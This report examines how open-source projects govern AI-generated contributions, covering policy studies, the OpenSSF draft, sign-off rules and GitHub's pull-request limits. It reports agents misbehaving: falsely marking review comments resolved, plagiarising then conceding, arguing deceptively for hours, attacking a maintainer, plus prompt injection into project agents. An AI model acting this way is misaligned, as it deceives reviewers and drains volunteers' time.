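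Somebody has to read each pull request, understand it, check that it is correct and secure, and consider whether the project can maintain it. At Kyverno more than one person normally looks. If two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on each pull request, the 20 take 20 hours of volunteers' time. If half of them then need a second round of 15 minutes per reviewer, the total is 25 hours. Even closing all 20 after a three-minute glance takes an hour, four times as long as they took to arrive. (Whoever sent them may have spent longer than 15 minutes preparing them, and the article doesn't report how good they were.)

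Security reports are an even greater burden, because maintainers drop other work to investigate them. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), maintainers describe a wave of AI-written reports that lack specific details. In February 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Manita and Amari write that reports were arriving at about eight times the normal rate and that none proved genuine, whereas more than 15% had in the past.

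On 30 October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) reported that a Linux Foundation Research survey had found that 25% of incoming pull requests were considered "AI slop". The survey also found that generative AI cut coding time in half. Both findings can be true because the person who saves time writing the code is often not the one who has to review it.

### What do the written rules allow?

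Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found rules about AI contributions in 245, or about one in eight. They added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI help with code and 14.9% forbid it.

Projects that permit AI usually set conditions. Of the policies, 67.3% require a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing, understanding or testing the change. Another common condition is disclosure, which 48.8% require, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. Projects are less tolerant of AI in discussions, where 27.8% of policies forbid it and 13.9% permit it. The policy of Nix, a package manager, includes the rule "Human communication must remain human".

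Other studies give different figures:

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary study by two of the same researchers | 118 policies, from 1,000 popular repositories | 78% allow AI help |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 projects with rules in force in February 2026 | 14 prohibit AI contributions, 40 set conditions, 13 apply their ordinary quality rules |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 policies | 83.3% allow or encourage AI help with code |
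| Manita and Amari | Six organisations | Two explicitly bar autonomous agents |

The rise from 78% to 83.3% may come from a difference in where the studies looked rather than from projects becoming more tolerant. The later study also searched the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, and a project with such a file is presumably more likely to welcome AI help.

Yang and colleagues found a larger share of bans, 21%, partly because they chose projects differently. They screened the 800 most popular repositories, found 37 projects with explicit rules, and added 30 more by following links from one policy to another. Following links works well for collecting a wide range of rules, but it is more likely to find strict policies that many others cite. Yang and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how common each approach is across open source.

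They also classified each project by its main reasoning, whereas Hora and colleagues recorded what each policy permitted. Of the 40 projects that mainly set conditions, 43% also excluded some AI contributions, such as pull requests generated entirely by a model. A researcher could classify those projects' policies as permissive or as partial bans.

Whether a project has a policy can be a matter of judgement. Manita and Amari treat CPython as having no AI-specific policy in February 2026, while Yang and colleagues quote its rule that maintainers may close unproductive AI-generated pull requests and block people who keep sending them.

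### Are autonomous agents mostly forbidden?

Hora and colleagues counted only 26 explicit bans on autonomous agents, which is about 9% of the policies if each ban comes from a different policy. Yet they conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden", even where projects allow AI help.

Their conclusion is still reasonable if it includes indirect bans. A ban on all AI code also covers an agent's code, and a requirement that a person review and understand every change rules out pull requests that nobody has read. Only three policies explicitly accept little human involvement. Most popular repositories, however, have no written policy.

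These clauses show how differently projects phrase their rules:

| Project | Clause | What the rule asks for |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models | "do not contribute to this repository" | Agents without human oversight must stop, and remove the project from their list of targets |
| DSPy, a toolkit for building software on language models | "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs" | The agent should have its user submit the change |
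| LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers | "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions" | A person must read the change before asking for a review |
| Fedora | "taken from a tool without changes" | Contributors must disclose AI use when this describes a significant part of their work |
| Linux kernel | "proper attribution helps track the evolving role of AI" | Contributors should credit the tools that helped |

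The llama.cpp and DSPy clauses are unusual because they address the agent directly. This takes the project almost no effort and may work on an agent that reads and follows the contribution guide. DSPy's version also gives the agent an acceptable alternative, but if the user then submits the change without reading it, the maintainers are hardly better off.

The same sentence, making the contributor "always the author" and "fully accountable", appears in LLVM's policy, webpack's *AI Usage Policy* and the first draft of Fedora's policy, described in Brockmeier's *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025). The Eclipse Foundation's draft *AI policy template* contains a similar rule. Shared wording helps people who contribute to several projects, but it also leaves the policies with the same omissions.

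Fedora's final rule is narrower than some of its drafts. The first draft encouraged disclosure but didn't require it, and a later one made non-disclosure an exception that contributors should be able to justify. LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) notes that the approved version requires disclosure only for substantial, unchanged output. Someone who lightly edits a generated patch could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

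### Comparing six organisations

Manita and Amari scored six organisations' policies from 0 to 5 on each of six dimensions. A policy scores 3 if it has a mandatory rule, 4 if it also treats autonomous agents separately, and 5 if it does both and has a way to check or enforce the rule.

| Dimension | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | SymPy | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
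| Responsibility | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of maintainers' time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 30** | **20** | **18** | **18** | **12** | **10** | **7** |

The individual scores are more useful than the totals. Matplotlib and OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud-computing projects, both have a total of 18, but for different reasons. Matplotlib forbids outside bots and agents from opening issues, sending pull requests or commenting, and may ban offenders and report them to GitHub. OpenInfra has detailed rules on disclosure and licensing but doesn't ban agents outright.

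The foundations with the lowest totals mostly wrote legal guidance about copyright. Apache's guidance dates from June 2023, before agents were sending pull requests to strangers' projects. The projects that review code themselves cared more about whether contributors understand their changes. LLVM expects contributors to be able to answer questions during review, which Manita and Amari take to mean answering without going back to the AI. LLVM also bars the use of AI on "good first issues".

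A high total score doesn't show that a policy works. A project that banned all AI contributions would probably score badly on disclosure and licensing, even though it would hardly need rules on either. Manita and Amari recommend that independent researchers repeat the scoring before anyone relies on it.

None of the six policies includes a mechanism, such as a limit on pull requests, to protect reviewers from too many submissions. A few other projects do set such limits, but Hora and colleagues found them in only three of their 281 policies. This is surprising, because the work of reviewing is the usual reason for having a policy.

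### Ban AI, require a responsible person, or judge only the result?

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The NetBSD operating system presumes that such code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone commits it. Both projects worry about copyright, because a model may reproduce someone else's code without its licence. A project that discovers this years later may have to rewrite everything built on that code. Reviewers can't be expected to catch this copying, because they would have to recognise the original.

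Readers of Brockmeier's article argued about how serious this risk is. Stefanha cited a study in which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, could reproduce almost the whole of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. Farnz pointed out that experienced programmers have also read a lot of other people's code and might repeat it. Stefanha replied that a person who copies code from a website can look up its licence, whereas a model's output comes without one, which is a real difference. But the Harry Potter example is an extreme case because the book is so famous, and it doesn't show how often a model copies protected code when someone asks it to fix a bug.

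Most projects accept AI help if a person takes responsibility for it. At CloudNativePG, which runs databases on Kubernetes, "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer" to a reviewer's question. This lets projects keep the benefits of AI tools while giving reviewers someone to ask when a change looks odd. Many projects also require contributors to disclose AI use, so that reviewers know how closely to look.

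Disclosure rules vary so much that a contributor who follows one project's rules may break another's. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks contributors to name the tool and say how much they used it. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tells contributors to remove trailers that list an AI as co-author. The Linux kernel stopped requiring contributors to name the model because it wanted to avoid "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Godot, a tool for making games, presumes that changes of fewer than 15 lines are too trivial to need disclosure.

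A smaller group of projects judges the contribution itself, regardless of the tools used to make it. Curl's rules on quality and licensing apply "independent if AI is used or not". The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of extensions for the command line, write that they are "not interested in policing tooling". Under rules like these, maintainers don't have to guess how somebody made a change, and they treat careless contributors the same whether or not they used AI. The rules also don't go out of date when the tools change.

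But as the matplotlib dispute showed, volunteers can't examine everything that arrives, so a project that takes this approach needs another way to limit what reaches reviewers. Curl, for example, immediately bans people who submit made-up security reports.

The best position for a project depends mainly on what it is worried about. Disclosure does little for a project that fears copyright claims, because maintainers who know that a model wrote the code still don't know where the model got it. If the real problem is a lack of time for review, a ban on copyright grounds turns away a lot of useful work. The positions are closer on autonomous agents. Projects that ban AI and projects that require a responsible person both have grounds to refuse a pull request that no one read before it was submitted, while projects that judge only the result would need another reason.

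### OpenSSF's proposed exceptions for bots

On 28 April 2026 Stephen Augustus proposed a common policy for OpenSSF's own projects in a pull request, *Add AI Contribution Policy for OpenSSF Technical Initiatives* (justaugustus, 2026). The policy would forbid autonomous contributions by default but allow AI-assisted work if a person directs it and reviews the result.

The proposal needed approval from seven members of OpenSSF's technical advisory council. On 28 May 2026, OpenSSF's newsletter still described the policy as a draft. Its September newsletter reports another council decision but does not mention the policy. The ban therefore still appears to be a proposal, and individual projects have been preparing their own rules in the meantime.

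Tracy Ragan worried in a comment on the draft that the ban would obstruct useful automation, such as bots that update dependencies. The draft exempts bots that OpenSSF approves before the policy takes effect. An earlier version exempted "existing" bots, but Augustus changed this because every newly approved bot would eventually count as existing.

Under the revised wording from OpenSSF, a project may permit an agent to act without approval each time if it meets four conditions:

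- The permission covers specific actions. Posting a summary of test results on pull requests is specific enough, but "act on PRs" is not.
- A named maintainer answers for what the agent posts and for withdrawing its access if it does harm.
- The project publishes the agent's account name so that reviewers can recognise it.
- Any maintainer can withdraw the permission if the agent's work is poor or harmful.

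The library with the date bug could use this exception for an agent that applies one of five labels to new issues, but not for a stranger's agent, because no maintainer would answer for it. A project also can't use the exception to allow activities that the policy prohibits outright.

The approval date is easy to check but is a poor guide to risk. Zach Steindler, another reviewer, raised the case of a bot that posts regular updates on votes. Nobody reads its messages before they appear, but no language model writes them. A similar bot that OpenSSF approved after the policy took effect would have to meet the new requirements, while an older bot whose developer later added a language model would apparently keep its exemption. Steindler suggested distinguishing scheduled from autonomous behaviour, and fixed from generated content. That would be more work for whoever approves the bots, but it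 would separate conventional bots from agents much better.

The draft at first required contributors to disclose any use of an AI tool. During the discussion, Augustus argued that a contributor's choice of tools doesn't change what a reviewer has to check, and limited compulsory disclosure to autonomous contributions and AI output that the contributor hasn't properly reviewed and can't fully explain. Reviewers most need to know about these cases, but careless contributors are least likely to admit to them.

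### What does a contributor certify?

Many projects ask contributors to "sign off" each commit under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short standard statement about where the code came from. For the date fix, the contributor would add a line with her name and email address:

```
Signed-off-by: Example Contributor <contributor@example.org>
```

A contributor who adds a Signed-off-by line certifies that she wrote the change, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence, or that it builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, she may submit under that licence. She doesn't certify that the code works or that she understands it, so projects that want those assurances have to ask for them separately.

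Some projects use a contributor licence agreement, which a person normally signs once. In June 2026 OpenSSL, a project whose encryption library much of the internet relies on, announced a new version of its agreement with clauses on AI. Anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution must sign the new version and declare the use in each commit message. People who don't use AI and have signed the old agreement can continue under it.

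An agent can type a sign-off line but can't make the promise it represents, just as it can't accept GitHub's terms of service. Manita and Amari point out that an agent has no legal standing to give a warranty and no insurable liability.

It is less obvious whether an agent may add the sign-off line for a person. In the discussion of OpenSSF's draft, Augustus initially asked why it mattered whether he typed the command himself or an agent did so under his guidance. Andrew McNamara replied that maintainers rely on the line as a sign that somebody guided and reviewed the change. If agents add it automatically, it no longer shows that anyone was involved. Another reviewer agreed that only a human should sign off and wanted a separate line for the tool. Several of the draft's own commits follow this pattern, listing Claude as co-author and Augustus in the sign-off.

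McNamara's rule seems worth having. Following it takes an honest contributor a few seconds, and if an agent signs by itself, maintainers can act on a clear violation. But like an attribution trailer, the line is only text, so it can't prove that the person read the code.

A person may also be unsure whether she can truthfully sign. If she wrote one sentence of instructions and a model wrote 500 lines, it isn't clear that she created the change "in part". Participants in the discussion noted that courts have tied copyright to human creative activity, so she may have no copyright in the code even if she can explain every line. The code may still be safe to use if nobody owns it, but if the model copied it from somebody else's work, using it could infringe their copyright.

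OpenSSF's draft asks contributors for reasonable diligence, such as checking the AI tool's terms and scanning its output for copied code. It doesn't ask for proof, which contributors usually can't give. One participant thought lawyers should help answer questions about the certificate, or answer them alone. This is sensible, since a contribution guide can't settle copyright law.

Yang and colleagues found that projects use "accountable" mainly to mean answering questions during review and standing behind the change afterwards. A contributor who doesn't do this may lose the project's trust or be banned. This sense is narrower than a lawyer's might be, because accepting responsibility for a change doesn't mean agreeing to pay for any damage the code causes.

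### When nobody knows the operator

Four of the six policies that Manita and Amari compared assign responsibility to "the contributor" but do not cover cases where no human contributor can be found. This is a practical problem because the Matplotlib agent's operator was anonymous. OpenInfra's *AI Policy* generally expects a person to submit contributions, which gives that person a chance to check for technical and legal problems first.

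Suppose an unknown agent sends a correct ten-line fix for the date bug. The maintainers could close the pull request, or one of them could write her own fix from the bug report and sign off on it. She could also adopt the agent's code, but then she would be vouching for its origin, which she can't trace. For ten lines, writing a new fix is probably quicker than investigating where the agent's came from. If the agent sends a 1,000-line feature, neither rewriting it nor vouching for it is attractive, so refusing it is usually the sensible choice.

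McNamara described a case that shows the risk. At a Microsoft project, an account he presumed to be an autonomous agent said it had been working on something similar to what the project needed. The maintainer accepted its contributions, which turned out to copy other work. The account admitted the connection to that work and credited it only after someone exposed the copying. A human plagiarist could have done the same, but the maintainer would at least have known that a person had made the false claim.

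The law doesn't fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act divides duties between those who provide an AI system and those who deploy it, which works only if someone can identify the deployer. Manita and Amari also found that none of the policies or regulations they examined covers an agent that publishes attacks on a maintainer after a rejection.

Requiring a name would be of limited help, because projects already accept work from people who use pseudonyms, and the xz attacker could have signed any certificate. A project can reasonably require a person it can reach, who will answer questions about the change and whom it can hold to the rules. An agent whose operator is unknown does not meet this requirement, even if its code is good.

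### Do bans punish the wrong people?

Jef Spaleta, Fedora's project leader, argued in 2025 that a strict ban would not stop people from using AI and would "only serve to keep people from talking about how they use it". Careful contributors would obey and lose a useful tool, and the project would know less about how its code was made because dishonest contributors would keep using AI without saying so.

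Lightspill, a reader of Brockmeier's article, replied that communities also forbid plagiarism and licence violations, and punish the cases they find, although they can't detect them all. A project could require contributors to affirm in each commit that they had not used a language model, so that anyone who broke the rule would also have to lie.

Lightspill is right that a rule can be useful without perfect enforcement, but a ban on AI-assisted changes also turns away careful contributors who obey it. Suppose 100 people would send such changes to a project. Sixty work carefully and would obey a ban, 20 work carelessly and would obey, and 20 work carelessly and would hide their use of AI. The ban keeps out 60 good contributions and 20 poor ones, and leaves the 20 poor ones that are hardest to recognise. This may still suit a project that fears copyright claims, because it removes 80% of the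 AI-assisted code, but it's a bad result for a project that mainly wants better pull requests.

Disclosure rules have much the same weakness. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, promise not to penalize contributors for using AI, but they reject pull requests when they suspect undisclosed use. A contributor who used no AI could be wrongly suspected and would have no easy way to prove that she wrote everything herself. Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how often contributors follow such rules.

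The objection is much weaker against a ban on autonomous contributions. A careful operator can comply by reading the agent's change, deciding that it's worth a reviewer's time and submitting it personally. That may take half an hour, but a maintainer would otherwise have to spend that time finding out whether anyone had checked the work. An operator who doesn't have time to check every pull request can submit fewer.

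Maintainers can also enforce part of such a ban without knowing what wrote the code. The Requests project's policy threatens a permanent ban for accounts that behave like bots, for example by sending masses of automated pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not". A single unread pull request could still get through, but the rule would probably cover an account that opened 20 in 15 minutes.

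## Which controls make the rules hold?

The maintainers of Requests can ban an account for sending 20 pull requests in 15 minutes, but by then the pull requests are already in their queue. Projects have therefore begun to add checks before pull requests reach the queue. Most of these checks also hinder honest newcomers, and a determined bot operator can pass nearly all of them.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests and issues

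In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, defined as people with write access (GitHub, 2026). On 17 June it added a milder control, which lets a project cap how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Anyone at the limit has to close a pull request, or get one merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Since August, organisations have been able to manage the cap for all their repositories in one place (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

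If Kyverno's maintainers had capped each account at two pull requests before the 20 arrived, and one account had sent them all, the reviewers would have had about two and a half hours of work instead of 25. An operator with ten accounts could still have sent all 20. That would breach GitHub's terms, but maintainers can't see who owns an account. The cap also applies to each project separately, and GitHub acknowledges that it doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories at once.

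Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at the agent-building project AutoGPT, says the cap has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says it lets his project keep accepting outside contributions at a level the maintainers can handle. Both endorsements appear in GitHub's own article about the feature, and neither includes figures.

The cap barely affects a newcomer with one fix, but the collaborators-only setting prevents her from sending a pull request, even though she can comment on other people's. To let her in, the project would have to give her write access, a far greater power than sending a pull request. A project that adopts this setting to keep out weak changes could therefore end up granting commit rights too freely. A cap with a list of exempt people avoids this problem.

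GitHub (2026) extended the collaborators-only setting to issues on 29 June. Since August, triagers have also been able to open issues under this setting (GitHub, *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) worries more about this restriction than about restrictions on pull requests, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems.

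Chiang also reports that since 28 October projects have been able to exempt people from the cap automatically if their account is old enough or they have had enough pull requests merged in that repository. This saves maintainers from keeping a list by hand. It also rewards operators for farming reputation or using old accounts, though the exemption only lets them add more pull requests to the queue.

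### A signature as a test for a human

AutoGPT's maintainers use their contributor licence agreement to check whether a person is involved. To sign it, a contributor has to open a browser and log in through GitHub on a separate website. If nobody has signed after a week, the maintainers close the pull request and invite the contributor to sign and reopen it. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Tindle recommends requiring a signed agreement for every project, whatever its licence. He says agents are bad at signing today, partly because most people don't want an agent logged in to GitHub in a browser with broad access to their account.

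Signing a contributor agreement takes an honest newcomer a few minutes, or longer if her employer has to agree first. There is some evidence that requiring a signature catches absent operators. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) says that during a flood of AI pull requests at tldraw, a toolkit for building drawing apps, even large ones stalled because their submitters had never signed the project's agreement.

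But a signature shows only that somebody with access to the account once completed a form. An operator can take a minute to sign and then let the agent keep contributing, because the agreement normally covers later contributions too. The check will also weaken as agents get better at using browsers. GitHub's article suggests that a checkbox accepting the code of conduct could serve the same purpose. This seems doubtful unless the box also requires a separate login, because an agent that can write a pull request's description can also tick a box in it.

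### Vouching and reputation scores

Vouch, a system that Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, requires someone already in the project to vouch for a newcomer. Hashimoto, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), says that people without a vouch can't contribute and that a project can "denounce" very bad users to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. At Ghostty, a terminal program that uses the system, a maintainer has to vouch for first-time contributors, who can then send further pull requests without asking again.

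A newcomer therefore has to win over a maintainer before anyone looks at her code. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, warn that people tend to form relationships with others like themselves, so vouching may narrow the pool of future maintainers. The game-making project Godot instead limits what newcomers work on. Under its announced policy (Godot, 2026), anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests starts with bug fixes and documentation. Newcomers don't need a contact inside the project, but maintainers still have to review whatever they send.

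An agent could earn a vouch as a person would, by discussing a bug sensibly for a few weeks. The vouch then stays with the account, whoever is using it. *You can contribute if you* (2026) found five projects, including Ghostty and the data library Polars, that exempt trusted contributors from their AI rules. This is convenient for people who have shown good judgement, but it means the accounts an attacker would most like to control get the least scrutiny.

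Reputation scores spread a maintainer's mistake to other projects. In *Show HN*, a programmer called rosslazer describes an index that collects Vouch's public lists from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically. A maintainer who vouches for somebody after a good conversation about one bug probably doesn't mean to admit that person to a hundred other projects. If the maintainer is wrong, all of those projects repeat the error without checking the account themselves.

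### Instruction files and required tests

AutoGPT's maintainers first tried to improve agents' pull requests with better guidelines and a wiki. Nothing changed, because the agents didn't look for them. The maintainers then put instructions in files that agents load as they work. They began with CLAUDE.md, found that Copilot and Codex ignored it, and moved the shared instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that covers the directory containing it. They also wrote "skills", instruction files that each include a short description of when an agent should load them.

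One instruction warns agents that the project will close any pull request that doesn't follow its template. The maintainers built a program to do this but never needed to run it, because the agents complied. People followed the template less consistently, so Tindle treats a missing section as a sign that the author is probably human and says he is "kinder" in those cases. This is good for newcomers, though an agent could leave out a section too.

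The template also asks for a test plan, and its wording prompts agents to load a skill that starts the program and tries the change. Tindle says AutoGPT now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, and that the ones it rejects are mostly working changes that don't fit its plans. He gives no counts, and the project introduced several measures, so it's hard to tell how much the instructions achieved. Having too many instructions made things worse by drawing agents' attention to irrelevant files.

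Automated tests apply whether or not an agent follows instructions. AutoGPT blocks backend changes unless tests exercise at least 80% of the code. Chiang reports that at curl nobody reviews a pull request until it has passed all 200 automated jobs, and that curl's author says pull requests have not been a problem there. Such rules may be harder to meet for a newcomer who has never written a test than for an agent. Running a stranger's code is also risky, so GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to approve automated workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request.

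Passing tests doesn't show that a change is worth having. Many of the pull requests that Ruiz later regretted had passed every check. Prose has no equivalent test. *You can contribute if you* lists seven projects, including NumPy, Matplotlib and the chat program Zulip, that accept disclosed AI code but forbid AI-written issue descriptions for this reason.

### Proof that a person approved a change

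An agent can type a sign-off, or even add a cryptographic signature if it has access to its operator's key. A project gets better proof of approval when it controls the approval step itself. GitHub now offers a "stage only" token for npm, which lets an automated workflow prepare a new version of a package for review. GitHub's issue tracker can also show why an agent wants to label or close an issue and let a maintainer review the change before it takes effect, according to an update listed with GitHub's *Confidential comments on repository security advisories*.

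These steps add no work for newcomers because they apply only to the project's own agents and releases. An agent could still get past them if it could use the approver's account, or if the approver clicked "approve" without reading.

Reviewers can check what a contributor has done more easily than whether she has thought about it. The AutoGPT project found that some agents marked reviewers' comments as resolved without touching the code. Its instructions now require the agent to fix the problem, upload the fix and reply with a link to the commit before marking the comment as resolved. A reviewer can open the link and see whether the relevant line has changed. This saves the reviewer from searching for a fix that doesn't exist, though it doesn't establish that a person was involved.

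Questioning contributors during review is a weaker test than it used to be. The agent at myNetwork answered accusations for hours and almost persuaded the student who had caught it.

### The governance manifest study

Reviewers also need to know what a change puts at risk and what evidence should come with it. In July 2026 Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, proposed that each project publish these requirements in a "governance manifest", a file that both people and agents can read. It contains:

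- Risk zones, which give each part of the project a level. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests are medium, the program's core logic is high, and login code, outside packages and automated workflows are critical.
- The evidence that each level calls for, such as test results, a linked issue and a list of known limitations.
- Rules on when a human contributor must confirm that she has inspected the change and takes responsibility for it.
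- Review gates, which are conditions that a change must meet before a maintainer considers merging it.

The fix to the imaginary date function would probably count as high risk. The contributor's agent would list the file it had changed, record the result of the new test and point out anything missing. The contributor would check and confirm this package, but would not have to hand over her prompts. A maintainer, perhaps with another agent's help, would then compare the package with the manifest and decide what to do.

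Gao and colleagues audited 50 public repositories, using data up to 14 June 2026. Of these, 58% had an instruction file for agents and 50% had at least some rule or marker concerning AI. Only 10% classified contributions by risk, and 4% specified what evidence AI-made or high-risk changes needed. None had a project-wide arrangement covering risk, evidence, responsibility and review gates. That last result is less striking because those are the functions of the manifest the researchers went on to propose, and a project can review changes well without setting them all out in one place. The researchers also chose the repositories for variety, so the percentages don't describe open source in general. But the audit suggests that projects have spent more effort telling agents how to write code than telling them what a reviewer will need.

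In the main test, 15 people each reviewed five sample changes with the help of an AI agent of their choice. The participants included doctoral students, professional programmers and one member of an open-source organisation. The changes ranged from a documentation edit to an automated workflow whose supporting evidence was only placeholder text. In 37 of the reviews, participants had ordinary material, such as the description, the code and the test output. In the other 38, they also had reports based on the manifest.

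With the reports, 37 of 38 reviews gave the project's exact risk level, compared with 15 of 37 without them, a difference of 56.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 42.1 to 71.8). But the reports included a summary of the risk, while reviewers with only the ordinary material had to guess a classification that the project had never shown them. The test therefore shows that reviewers use this information when they have it, but not that they find more bugs or malicious code.

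Gao and colleagues also report that reviewers became better at noticing missing evidence and at recognising whether a person had confirmed the change and whether it should go ahead. The main paper gives exact counts only for risk, so the size of these improvements is unclear. Participants rated how well the material supported their review at 6.14 out of 7 with the reports and 3.27 without them. Some of the largest differences were for evidence and the contributor's confirmation. Participants could see which tasks had the reports, so their ratings may partly reflect what they thought the reports were for.

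Another 15 people prepared 45 packages from the contributor's side. All 45 were right about the risk level, the contributor's confirmation and the need for a maintainer's review, and 41 also passed a strict format check. No one changed the agent's evidence or risk level before confirming them. The drafts were already right on the main points, so this doesn't show that the participants were careless or that they would have caught a mistake.

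Preparing a package takes an honest newcomer extra time, though the participants found the work manageable. A dishonest contributor could have an agent invent the whole package. Gao and colleagues accept that preventing this would require other controls, such as signatures or identity checks. They have not tried the manifest in a working project.

### Curl, tldraw and Flue narrow entry

Curl's bug bounty, which paid for security reports, officially ended on 31 January 2026, removing a reason to send bad reports. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". According to Chiang, the programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities since April 2019 and paid out more than $100,000. From 2025, fewer than 5% of reports proved genuine.

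The payments, which averaged roughly $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability, help to explain the problem. Someone who submitted 200 reports and had only one confirmed would still earn almost $6 per report, which is worthwhile if a model writes each one in a minute, but the maintainers would have to investigate all 200.

Ending the payments also takes away honest researchers' reward, although they can still report flaws. When the bounty closed, curl moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. On 25 February, *curl security moves again* (2026) called that move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne. Curl still accepts outside pull requests.

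In January, Ruiz announced that tldraw would soon start closing outside pull requests automatically. He and his team use AI themselves, and he had no objection to it. The pull requests looked good and the team had merged some, but the contributors often ignored the template and had sent dozens of other pull requests to dozens of projects.

Some of the trouble began with Ruiz's own agent. He used a command that turned a few hurried words about a bug into a well-formed issue. When the agent misunderstood him, it described a bug that didn't exist, and outsiders' agents sent fixes for it without anyone checking whether the issue made sense. The bad pull requests at tldraw had linked issues, so projects that plan to require a linked issue with every pull request may still receive bad ones. GitHub is exploring such a requirement, according to its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*.

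Ruiz said the closure would last at least until GitHub gave projects better control over who could contribute. GitHub has since added several such controls, but MacManus still listed tldraw among the closed projects in September. Ruiz's other reason may matter more: he asks why he would want someone else to write the code if that is now the easy part.

Flue, a toolkit for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it reports or fixes a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. A newcomer's observation can still reach the maintainers, but the project doesn't merge her code. This doesn't stop an agent's operator from filling the project with generated ideas.

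Accepting requests from outsiders instead of code does not protect a project's own agents from prompt injection, since the agents may have more strangers' text to read. Flue grew out of Astro's triage system, which runs its agents in isolation and separates their reasoning from the actions they may take, according to Cloudflare's *How we built a software factory*. Any project that accepts requests in place of code needs a similar separation.

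### Where will new maintainers come from?

Robles and German object to closing pull requests mainly because contributors become maintainers by sending code and having it reviewed. They learn how the project works, and its maintainers see how they handle criticism. The Zig programming language's policy describes the review of a first pull request as an investment in a possible future contributor. If outsiders can't send code, current members have to choose whom to invite, often with less information about them. A small team with good agents may produce more than ever but have nobody ready to replace a member who leaves.

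Closing a project to outside pull requests also changes which features get built. A user who needs an unusual feature can no longer write it and submit it for review. She can only ask the maintainers to build it, and they may have other priorities.

The reply is that review now takes too much time to be a good way of finding new maintainers. Suppose a project reviews 100 newcomers' first pull requests a year, spends an hour on each, and gains two maintainers. That is 50 hours per maintainer. If nine agent pull requests now arrive for every one from a newcomer, and reviewers can't tell them apart, it rises to 500 hours. A maintainer who understands the problem can have her own agent write the change, often with less effort than reviewing someone else's. She will also have to maintain the code for years, whoever wrote it.

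The reply justifies limiting outside code, but it doesn't replace the lost training. Robles and German want projects to plan for succession instead of assuming it will happen on its own, but they don't want pull requests reopened to everyone either. Chiang suggests that outsiders review changes and write tests that reproduce bugs, and that projects recognise this work as a contribution. GitHub's collaborators-only setting still lets outsiders comment on pull requests, so a newcomer could show her judgement there before a maintainer invites her to send code.

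A company such as tldraw can also hire its next maintainer. A volunteer project usually can't, so it has more to lose by closing this path and would probably do better with a cap and a few tasks reserved for newcomers. This is still a prediction, because Robles and German name only five projects with the new restrictions, and it may take years to see whether those projects have trouble replacing their maintainers.

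### Controls against five kinds of case

In the table, **E** marks a judgement based on an incident, a test or a maintainer's report, and **R** marks one based on reasoning about how the control works.

| Control | Flood of weak changes | Openly labelled agent | Agent in a trusted account | Deceptive agent with sock puppets | Injection into the project's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open pull requests | Helps (E) | Slows it down (R) | No effect (R) | Little effect, as each account has its own cap (R) | No effect (R) |
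| Pull requests from collaborators only | Stops the code, but issues may increase (R) | Keeps its code out (R) | No effect (R) | Stops the code, but not emails or issues (R) | Little effect while strangers can open issues (E) |
| Signed contributor agreement | Helps (E) | Admits it once the operator signs (R) | No effect (R) | Little effect (R) | No effect (R) |
| Vouching | Helps (R) | Leaves the choice to a maintainer (R) | No effect (E) | Helps if strangers can't vouch (R) | Helps if only vouched people can start the agent (E) |
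| Instruction files | Help (E) | Help (E) | Little effect (R) | Little effect (R) | Make it worse if an attacker replaces them (E) |
| Required tests | Help with broken code (E) | Help with broken code (E) | Little effect (R) | Little effect (R) | No effect (R) |
| Manifest and evidence package | Unclear (R) | Helps reviewers judge the risk (E) | Little effect (R) | Little effect, as it can invent evidence (R) | No effect (R) |
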